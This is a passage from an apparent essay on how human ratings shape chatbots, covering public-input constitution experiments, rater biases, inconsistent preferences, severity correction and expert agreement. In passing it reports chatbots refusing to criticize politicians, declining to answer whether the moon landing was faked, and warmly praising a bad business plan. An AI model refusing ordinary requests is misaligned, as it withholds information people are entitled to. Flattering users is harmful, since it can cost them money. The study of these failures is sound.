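Coyne recommends using evidence about people's views to decide whether a chatbot should reproduce offensive words from popular songs, because this is a question about community standards. But it is hard to decide which community to ask. If a slur targets 2% of the population, a representative sample of a thousand will include only about twenty people from the targeted group, and their ratings will barely move the average. Coyne accepts that a wide range of raters may matter more than proportional representation when the aim is to discover harms, since the people at risk often notice them first.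 That seems right here too. A developer could report the targeted group's ratings separately so that the average doesn't hide them.

His political case is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He assigns it to authority because he thinks declining raises questions of democratic legitimacy, even though the question has a correct answer. This works only if the raters decide whether the chatbot answers, and not what it answers. A representative panel can't change the fact that Joe Biden won, just as it can't change what dose is safe.

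Even when raters vote for a model to refuse a request, they can harm people outside their group. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that a model's refusal to criticize politicians or governments can suppress speech in every product built on that model. It adds that some of these restrictions may reflect governments' efforts to stifle criticism. A panel in one country could therefore restrict what a chatbot says to users in another, who had no vote.

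### When is a crowd good evidence?

The evidence role relies on many raters being right more often than one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when this is true. His jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, that the raters judge independently, and that each has the same probability p of being right. For an odd number of raters n, the probability that the majority is right is

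P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n.

k is the number of raters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. The formula adds the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of the raters are right.

Adding raters makes a majority vote more accurate only if each rater is right more than half the time. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority of eleven raters is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, these figures are about 25% and 2%.

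Raters could easily be right less than half the time on a medication question if the wrong dose comes in the better-written answer. Hiring more of them would then make the company more confident in the wrong dose. Even when raters do better than chance, a crowd may be an expensive way to find the right answer. It takes about forty people who are right 60% of the time to match one pharmacist who is right 90% of the time.

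It is harder to find raters who make independent errors than to find many raters. If raters shared every error, a thousand would be no more accurate than one. Suppose they share only some, so that a fluent wrong answer fools all of them on one question in five, and on the rest each rater is right 75% of the time. Each rater is then right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.75), but the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many raters there are, because they all get the same fifth of the questions wrong.

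A developer should therefore look for raters who make different mistakes. A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose that a patient would miss, and a patient may notice that the instructions are hard for patients to understand. The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, so it doesn't justify asking a crowd how excitable a chatbot should be or when it should stay out of politics. If the public has a right to decide such things, the reason must be something other than accuracy.

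### Anthropic's experiment with public rules

The clearest attempt to give the public that kind of say is an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. It builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model compares answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's staff had compiled the company's existing constitution, but for the experiment members of the public voted on the principles, so they set the rules for rating without rating any answers.

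Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, and could add a statement of their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

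Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree, then ranked the statements by the result rather than by overall popularity. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.57, below the effective cutoff of 0.723. It would fail even if the first group were twice as large as the second, in which case more than 80% of all participants would have agreed with it.

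*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. Principles that most participants support do end up governing everyone, but the scoring makes it harder for the larger group to impose its will. The scoring does much less to protect a minority inside either group. If disabled participants voted like everyone else on most statements, the software would not treat them as a separate group, and they could not block a statement that everyone else liked.

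The researchers also made several choices that no participant voted on. They chose the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction to the model, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They had good technical reasons for this, and had several people do the merging independently. But participants who wanted a constitution with just ten firm rules had no way to get one.

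About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and described good behavior more often than bad. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question leaves out information. The two models scored almost the same on a broad test of knowledge and in mathematics, where the public model scored 85.6% and the other 85.2%.

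The models also behaved differently in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public model was more likely to decline political opinion questions. Its answers resembled those of Americans slightly less than the other model's did, at every point from very conservative to very liberal. That isn't necessarily a failure, because people may well want a chatbot to keep its opinions to itself, even if they share their own.

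Huang and colleagues went back to paid raters to find out which model people preferred, and found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' harm scores differed by 22 Elo points, equivalent to a win rate of about 53%. It is unclear which model did better, because the paper labels the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another.

The experiment shows that public votes can change a model, but it is weaker evidence that the model follows the principles people voted for, since the researchers had no direct test of whether it followed each one. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated this. Participants also didn't deliberate with one another or decide what should happen when two principles conflict, so the model had to resolve conflicts without their guidance. For example, "be helpful" and "be impartial" can both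 win large majorities and still require different answers to the same question.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic* reports that OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to take part in governing AI. The company later published its own exercise in gathering public input, in August 2025.

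In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged answers to questions on which reasonable people might differ. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI chose. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers, explained their ranking, and scored criteria for a good answer. They could also write their own criteria.

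To check whether these preferences matched its Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. It didn't ask participants to read the document. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. The Spec is vague enough that a different model might have ranked the answers differently. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on earlier data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules OpenAI wrote.

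The researchers and an AI model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company clarified its guidance on political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because participants had judged individual answers without considering, for example, what would happen if someone used the same permission to mass-produce political persuasion. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* separately prohibit individualized campaign messages, even when a person reviews them first.

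The exercise changed the wording of a document. OpenAI said the revisions would appear in its next release, but it did not report comparing its models' behavior before and after the revisions. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at the participants' reasons. It released about 15,000 of the criteria that participants had scored or written, covering 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. One criterion was that the chatbot should state a clear moral objection, and another was that it should stay neutral and avoid scolding him. The researchers also made a shorter list for each prompt by keeping up to four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict, and the list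 for this prompt includes neither of those two.

The short lists are useful summaries. In a separate study with 982 participants, people preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time. But Hitzig and colleagues warn that the lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. A company might want the public to decide questions like whether to scold the manager, but removing conflicts hides those questions.

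In Coyne's terms, OpenAI used its participants as evidence about people's views, because it never agreed to be bound by them. Anthropic's experiment came closer to giving participants authority, since their votes largely determined which principles went into the constitution. But the researchers decided how many principles there would be and what to do with the resulting model.

### Should the public have a say at all?

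In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes giving more people a direct part in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing forms of government and uses resources in ways that can create new injustices. He also expects participants to overlook moral problems, and doubts that participation is the right remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

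Much of this is persuasive. An elected legislature has a better claim to speak for Americans than 1,002 people from a survey company's panel, and it can bind every developer at once. But legislatures rarely decide whether a chatbot should explain the moon landing or scold a sexist manager, and in many countries it would be alarming if they did. If nobody else decides, someone at the company will. Asking a thousand people first is a modest improvement, as long as nobody treats their answers as having the authority of an election.

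The company may reply that it is entitled to make these decisions. Coyne gives this some weight, since developers have a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in free speech. He thinks it strongly supports extension for style and helpfulness, and slightly supports it elsewhere. This seems right for a choice between a cheerful and a formal tone, partly because a user who dislikes the result can often change the settings or go elsewhere. But the argument gets weaker as style starts to affect what people believe. The company's right to choose a friendly voice doesn't cover a chatbot that warmly praises a bad business plan, which may cost the user her savings.

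Another worry is that public input lets companies avoid blame. If a chatbot causes harm by following a rule that the public supported, its developer can blame the public. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting a term from earlier work on how technology can obscure who made a decision. He notes that extension has the advantage of leaving responsibility with the developer.

OpenAI's exercise is partly open to this charge. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control". That is a grand description of a survey whose results the company was free to reject. But OpenAI published the data, said that its own reviewers made the decisions, and conceded that a heavily automated process might not offer enough legitimacy. A company can also give the public a binding say and still accept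 liability for the consequences, as a hospital does when it follows a patient panel's advice. Publishing every proposal with the reason for accepting or rejecting it would help outsiders see whether the public ever got something the company didn't want.

People who never use the product have the least say in how it is rated. A manager who wants to avoid hiring women might give a thumbs up to an answer that helps him. The woman he turns down will not see the conversation, let alone rate it. A representative panel might include someone like her, but only by chance, and Anthropic and OpenAI both screened participants in ways that made non-users less likely to take part. Anthropic excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, and OpenAI excluded anyone who couldn't read English.

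Developers could deliberately recruit affected people as witnesses to harms that users and designers tend to miss. This would fit Coyne's evidence role without treating the witnesses as representatives of the public. But being affected by an answer doesn't guarantee that someone will judge it well. The tenant's old landlord can explain how a false accusation in a chatbot's draft letter would harm him, and the developer should listen. If he also rates the answer about the deadline, he has an incentive to prefer one that tells her she is too late.

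## Do honest ratings measure what they are meant to?

Even if a company kept out raters with something at stake, like the landlord, and gave the rest good pay and plenty of time, they would still make some errors that collecting more ratings can't remove. These are errors that most raters share, errors caused by how the company asks for ratings, and errors that affect one model more than another.

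### Assertive wording and length

The tenant who preferred the wrong deadline may have been swayed by how sure the answer sounded. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much this matters. They had several language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions about style. One instruction was to write authoritatively, as if the model knew the topic very well, and another was to sound cautious and uncertain. Two others were to use technical language and to use words that suit a child.

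Crowdworkers saw only the finished answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group marked which kinds of error each answer contained, and could use Wikipedia or Google to check facts. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers' and researchers' counts of factual errors, excluding answers in which the model refused the task, were as follows.

| Style of answer | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
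|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The crowdworkers' figure was more than half the researchers' figure for cautious answers and less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and claimed less. Technical language made little difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

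The researchers' percentages are rough. They checked 300 answers for factual errors across five styles, or about 60 per style if they split them evenly, so a few answers either way would change the figures. The crowdworkers also worked faster than one would like. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes a pair.

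The raters were paying attention, though. In an earlier round, the researchers sometimes swapped in an answer to a different question, and raters scored it lower more than 97% of the time. But raters also reported more factual errors in these answers, even though their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the question. A rater who has decided an answer is bad may start to see mistakes that aren't there.

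Checking one claim at a time probably helps. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two of the authors used the web to check 109 claims from AI-written English biographies and agreed on 88.1% of them. Both could still be wrong where they agreed, but raters usually agree much less about which answer they prefer.

Even when raters notice a factual error, they may not take many points off for it. Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other kind of error, and that factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, perhaps partly because better answers sound more assertive. But if raters reward the tone itself, a developer who trains on their scores may get a model that sounds more confident but is no more accurate.

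Raters who had just checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that depended more on those errors. A company that cares about accuracy could therefore ask raters about facts before overall quality. Asking raters how confident they are is less promising. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments that did or didn't contain a logical fallacy. Their confidence differed much less between the two kinds of comment than their ratings of the logic did, so a confident rating was weak evidence that a comment was sound.

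The evidence on length is mixed. Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred longer answers until the answers began to repeat themselves. Another experiment from 2023, by Bansal, Dang and Grover, found no real difference in length between the answers people chose and those they rejected. But that experiment capped answers at roughly a hundred words, so their lengths may have varied too little to affect raters' choices. A longer answer can also deserve its higher rating if it includes something useful, such as the free dispute service that the tenant needed to know about.

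These experiments used models from 2023, so the exact figures won't apply to current ones. Raters are probably still biased towards assertive wording, because noticing a confident tone is much easier than checking a fact.

### When scores and choices disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal and colleagues tested whether scoring answers and choosing between them give the same result. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. They then converted the scores into choices, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of the 500 pairs.

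The two methods disagreed on about 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements were mild. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which can easily happen when both answers deserve a 6 but one is slightly nicer to read. The methods picked opposite winners in 14% of pairs. That is still a lot, because when both methods picked a winner, they contradicted each other about a third of the time.

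Some of the 60% disagreement between scores and choices may be ordinary disagreement between people, since Bansal and colleagues collected the two independently. They also measured how well raters agreed when everyone was choosing, giving full credit for a match and half credit if only one of the two verdicts was a tie. By this measure, a fourth rater agreed with the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time. The same rule gives 63.1% agreement between scores and choices (40.6 plus half of 45). The comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the disagreement would have appeared even if everyone had used the same method.

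Whether people score answers or choose between them may still affect which model wins. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5 because it was cheaper than people. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to a question, and had people compare the picks with answers from a third model. When people judged by choosing, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the score-trained one.

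It is hard to say why scoring answers and choosing between them give different results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people give higher scores to denser answers but care more about accuracy when they choose. Yet in one of their examples, the raters who chose liked an answer for being dense, while those who scored marked it down for the same reason. Bansal and colleagues also found that the two methods disagreed more often when the answers were close in quality, so the method should matter less when one answer is obviously better.

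### Does the rater have an opinion to report?

When two answers are close, a rater may not have a preference until someone asks for one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether ratings reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response and propose ways to identify each.

A non-attitude is a rating from someone who has no opinion, given perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were close to random. Showing raters the same item again later is therefore a test for non-attitudes. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

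Raters form constructed preferences on the spot, from whatever stands out to them. A developer can detect these preferences by asking the same thing in different words. For example, one rater scored the harmfulness of two requests for dangerous ways to run a nuclear reactor. She gave 100 to the one that mentioned ignoring alarms and 0 to the one that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. Constructed preferences still contain some information. A rater who picks answer A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably use it.

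A measurement artifact comes from the rating task, for example when the rater misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer. Swapping the order of two answers can expose a rater who always picks the first. Obviously bad answers are also useful for testing raters. One PRISM rater gave 47 on one occasion and 1 on another to a reply that only repeated the user's question.

A rater's genuine preferences should stay the same when a question is repeated or reworded, fit her related views and predict what she does. But they may not be about the quality the developer wants to measure. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the developer meant "kind". To discover this misunderstanding, the developer would have to interview raters or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

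Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. But in more than half of those 136, the two answers weren't identical, so the raters may have had good reasons for scoring them differently. Only 44 pairs had the same question, answer and model. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

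Those numbers don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general, because the researchers classified only the inconsistent ones. They also had to rely on judgment. They labeled all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't imagine a real preference that would explain the changes. Their label is plausible, but the repeat test shows only that a rating changed, not whether the rater had no opinion, reconsidered or misclicked.

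To test whether rewording a request changes its ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. People scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred 24% of the time on the reactor requests, but 5% of the time on two harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied.

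One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and not everyone would agree with those decisions. The second reactor request asked how to maximize power output, which may sound like an ordinary engineering goal to someone who skims the rest. Still, the average harm scores for the two reactor requests differed by 15 points, a large effect for wording to have on a safety judgment.

### What changes without the inconsistent raters?

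Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of requests and moves average scores by about 13 points, but their detailed results support smaller effects.

To measure inconsistency, they grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of her scores in random groups of the same size.

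A ratio well below 1 means she scores requests on one theme more alike than requests in general, while a ratio near 1 means her scores vary about as much within the theme as they do overall.

The researchers then split the raters at the median by consistency. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

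To reach verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and used a cutoff of 50 to decide whether the majority considered it harmful. Leaving out the inconsistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%, compared with drawing from everyone. Leaving out the consistent half instead changed 11 verdicts, or 7%. The reported 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, so it overstates the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

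A rate of one in nine would still matter to a company deciding which requests its chatbot should refuse, but the rate should be lower on a more ordinary mix of requests. Li and colleagues deliberately filled their dataset with borderline requests, on which verdicts flip easily. They aimed to take 64% of the requests from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, and only 2% from the two extremes.

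It is also unclear whether the removed raters were worse. Suppose one rater gives a 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and a 90 to a request for methods. Her scores within that theme vary because she read the requests carefully. A second rater gives 95 to anything that mentions self-harm, so she scores as more consistent under the formula. The second rater will also give higher harm scores on average, which might explain part of the 13-point gap.

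Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering raters this way produces a better reward model. They also concede that many rating tasks probably capture stable preferences, particularly those with clear differences in quality. Their evidence is more worrying for close or value-laden questions, such as whether a chatbot should give an opinion on a controversial celebrity. Some disagreement on such questions reflects real differences in values, which a developer would lose by filtering it out as noise.

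Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among raters who passed attention checks and depended on the wording and the type of content. Demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters, so a company couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters when hiring.

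A company could instead repeat some questions, which is fairly cheap. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. The company would at least learn which of its ratings were unstable, even if it couldn't tell why.

### Severe and lenient raters

A rater can be consistent and still give higher or lower scores than other raters to answers of the same quality. Some raters also keep to the middle of the scale, which makes good and bad answers look more alike, while others favor the extremes. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) corrects for such effects with methods from educational testing, where a student's grade shouldn't depend on who marks the essay.

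Suppose a severe rater and a lenient rater divide up ten answers from each of two models and score them on a scale from 1 to 7. By chance, the severe rater gets most of Model X's answers and the lenient rater gets most of Model Y's.

| | Severe rater | Lenient rater | Raw average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 8 answers, each scored 4 | 2 answers, each scored 6 | 4.4 | 5 |
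| Model Y | 2 answers, each scored 3 | 8 answers, each scored 5 | 4.6 | 4 |

Model Y has the higher raw average, even though both raters scored Model X a point higher. The lenient rater gives each model two points more than the severe rater does. Adding one point to every score from the severe rater and subtracting one from every score from the lenient rater corrects for this, and Model X's average is then one point higher than Model Y's.

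The correction works only because both raters scored both models. If the severe rater had scored only Model X and the lenient rater only Model Y, the averages would have been 4 and 5, and nobody could have told from the scores whether Model X was worse or its rater was harsher. A company that collects scores therefore needs to give its raters some overlapping work. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid the problem, which is partly why Arena uses them.

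With more raters and several criteria, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a formula called the many-facet Rasch model. It assumes that

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k.

P_k is the probability that a rater gives an answer the score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below. θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ is the rater's severity. τ_k is the added difficulty of getting the higher of those two scores from this rater, which allows for people who avoid the ends of the scale. Fitting the formula estimates θ, δ, ρ and τ_k together, much as Arena's formula estimates models' strengths from votes.

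Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried this on news summaries that 15 trained raters had scored for an earlier OpenAI study. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people. The raters who had scored one of these two models were severe and tended to use the middle of the scale, so its raw average was probably too low.

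Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish rightly call their results a proof of concept. They fitted the formula separately for each summarizer because the data didn't allow them to estimate a version that included the summarizer as a term. This makes it harder to know whether the corrected scores for different summarizers are on the same scale. They also had no independent measure of which summaries were best, so we can't tell whether the new ranking is closer to the truth than the old one.

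A correction for severity also can't remove an error that all the raters share. If assertive wording leads every rater to score an answer too high, the corrected score will be too high as well. If a rater who looks everything up gives lower scores than her colleagues, the correction may treat her as severe and raise her scores, including those she gave to wrong answers.

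## Are experts better raters than ordinary users?

A company that worries its raters will all miss the same errors could hire people who know the subject. Whether this helps depends on what the company wants to learn, because people use "expert" to describe at least three different abilities.

Suppose a father asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) to give his daughter. He says that she weighs 16 kg and has had a fever for six days, and that his bottle contains 250 mg per 5 ml. The chatbot replies, kindly and clearly, that she needs 240 mg, which is 10 ml.

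The father gives the answer a thumbs up because it was quick and he could follow it with a crying child on his arm. A doctor confirms that 240 mg is right for a 16 kg child, at 15 mg per kilogram, but marks the answer down because a child with a six-day fever needs an examination. A pharmacist notices that 10 ml would be the right amount of a weaker syrup, one with 120 mg in every 5 ml. But 10 ml of the father's syrup contains 500 mg, more than twice the intended dose.

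The doctor and the pharmacist both have subject knowledge, though of different subjects. The father knows his own needs, including whether he could find the number and understand it. The doctor, who stopped checking at the milligrams, may have lacked skill at rating, which medical training doesn't necessarily teach. A skilled rater reads each answer to the end, applies the same standard to the hundredth answer as to the first, and admits when a question is beyond her.

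Raters need subject knowledge to judge a dose, a legal deadline or a mathematical proof. Rating skill may be enough when everything they need is on the screen, as when checking a summary against the original article. Only the user can say whether an answer addressed what they meant to ask.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Mental health looks like a good field for expert raters, since a bad answer can do great harm and psychiatrists train for years to talk to people in distress. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely three certified psychiatrists agreed when rating AI answers. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary people with problems such as psychosis, self-harm or ADHD, and had four AI models answer each one. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists independently scored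 all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy, likelihood of harm and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer explained the limits of an AI. They did not know which model had written each answer.

The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

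ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_error).

V_answers is the variance between answers, V_raters is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and V_error is the remaining variance. Perfect agreement would give 1, and by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' results ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and the result for all eight qualities together was 0.269.

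In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and didn't penalize safe answers for being shallow. Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat and not try again. Expert C stressed that the right answer depends on the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see. C therefore wanted answers to state that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Few did, and C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. A was content if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave an average of 3.8 for boundaries.

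Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither averaging nor a larger pool of raters can resolve this kind of disagreement. In one sense, averaging does work. The reliability of an average of k raters is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC).

The paper reports a reliability of 0.525 for the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings. If other psychiatrists disagreed to the same extent, averaging the ratings of nine would raise reliability above 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent. For ratings of boundaries, it would take 32 psychiatrists to pass that threshold.

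But a reliable average can still be useless. The midpoint between A's and C's average scores for boundaries is about 3, which doesn't tell a developer whether to add the reminder. Hiring 32 psychiatrists would make the average more precise, but it would still depend on how many of them thought like C. So the conclusion seems right on this point. Somebody has to decide whether a chatbot should always remind people that it is an AI. After that, a rater doesn't need to be a psychiatrist to check for the reminder. A developer who discarded C's scores as outliers might never notice that there was a decision to make. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) also treats expert disagreement as something to study, not just as a fault in the data.

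The study is weaker evidence that psychiatrists can't recognize a dangerous answer. If most answers are about equally good, V_answers is small, and the ICC will be low even if the raters are rarely more than a point apart. The psychiatrists' scores were typically about half a point from the average for that answer. They differed most over hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, at 0.60 points each, and least over ADHD, at 0.46. That difference is real but small on a five-point scale.

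The harm scores are also hard to interpret. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treat high harm scores as a sign of more harm. C's average score for severity of harm was 4.73. If high scores mean more harm, C thought nearly every answer from four well-known models was about as dangerous as possible, so it's more plausible that high scores mean less harm. In that case, C was strict about disclaimers but fairly satisfied with safety, which doesn't fit the paper's description of C as finding the answers both harmful and inadequate. The psychiatrists were also interviewed after they rated the answers, so they may have explained some scores by principles they hadn't consciously applied.

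### Broad verdicts and narrow questions

Experts in other fields also agree poorly when asked for broad verdicts. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored an AI's advice to managers, and the average correlation between two experts' scores was only 0.158. Most scores were close to the maximum, so there were again few differences for the experts to agree on. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, though the study collected only 50 judgments.

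Narrower questions tend to produce more agreement. *Rating Roulette* (2025) examines an older set of expert ratings of summaries. The experts' chance-corrected agreement was 0.798 on whether a summary was consistent with its source, but 0.398 on whether its content was relevant. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two clinically trained raters look for particular behaviors in an AI's replies to distressed people on Reddit. Their agreement was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on how far it offered another way of seeing events, and 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's own view.

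These coefficients aren't strictly comparable, and narrow questions may not be the only explanation. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three PhD students in health informatics reached agreement of 0.63 to 0.78 when they rated replies to health misinformation, partly on overall quality. They may have agreed because they had similar training, and their agreement doesn't show that their ratings were correct.

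OpenAI built HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from narrow questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), they wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion adds or subtracts points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). For the father's question, one criterion might add points for recommending an examination, and another might subtract points for giving a volume that doesn't match the bottle.

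Physicians write HealthBench's marking scheme, but a language model, GPT-4.1, does the routine marking. OpenAI checked it against 60,896 grades that physicians had given to 29,511 answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample and got an average F1 score of 0.707, close to OpenAI's 0.709. Coin tosses would score about 0.5 if the answers met half the criteria, so the model is useful but far from perfect as a marker. The marking scheme also captures only the expert knowledge that physicians write into it. If no physician wrote a criterion about the strength of the syrup, an answer that gives the wrong volume loses no marks for it.

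OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asks experts for broad verdicts but gives them much more time. It recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, who had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. They compared unlabeled pieces of work, such as slide decks and spreadsheets, that models and other professionals had produced for the same request. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Corrected for chance, that would be 0.42 if there were two equally likely outcomes, though experts could also call a tie.

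The outputs were unlabeled, but the experts may sometimes have guessed which model produced them, because Claude's often used the first person and Grok's occasionally named the model. The experts rated Claude Opus 4.1 best of the models tested in 2025, particularly for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. Even experts who spend an hour on a comparison care how the work looks, perhaps rightly, since their clients do too.

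### Experts and lay raters on the same answers

In Chi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 answered each Reddit post three times: once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers used two other AI models, which agreed fairly well with the clinical raters, to analyze about 9,000 such replies. The "friend" endorsed users' interpretations more than the "therapist" did and offered fewer alternatives. But 94 American adults recruited online, who saw some of the replies, rated the two about equally helpful, at 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4.

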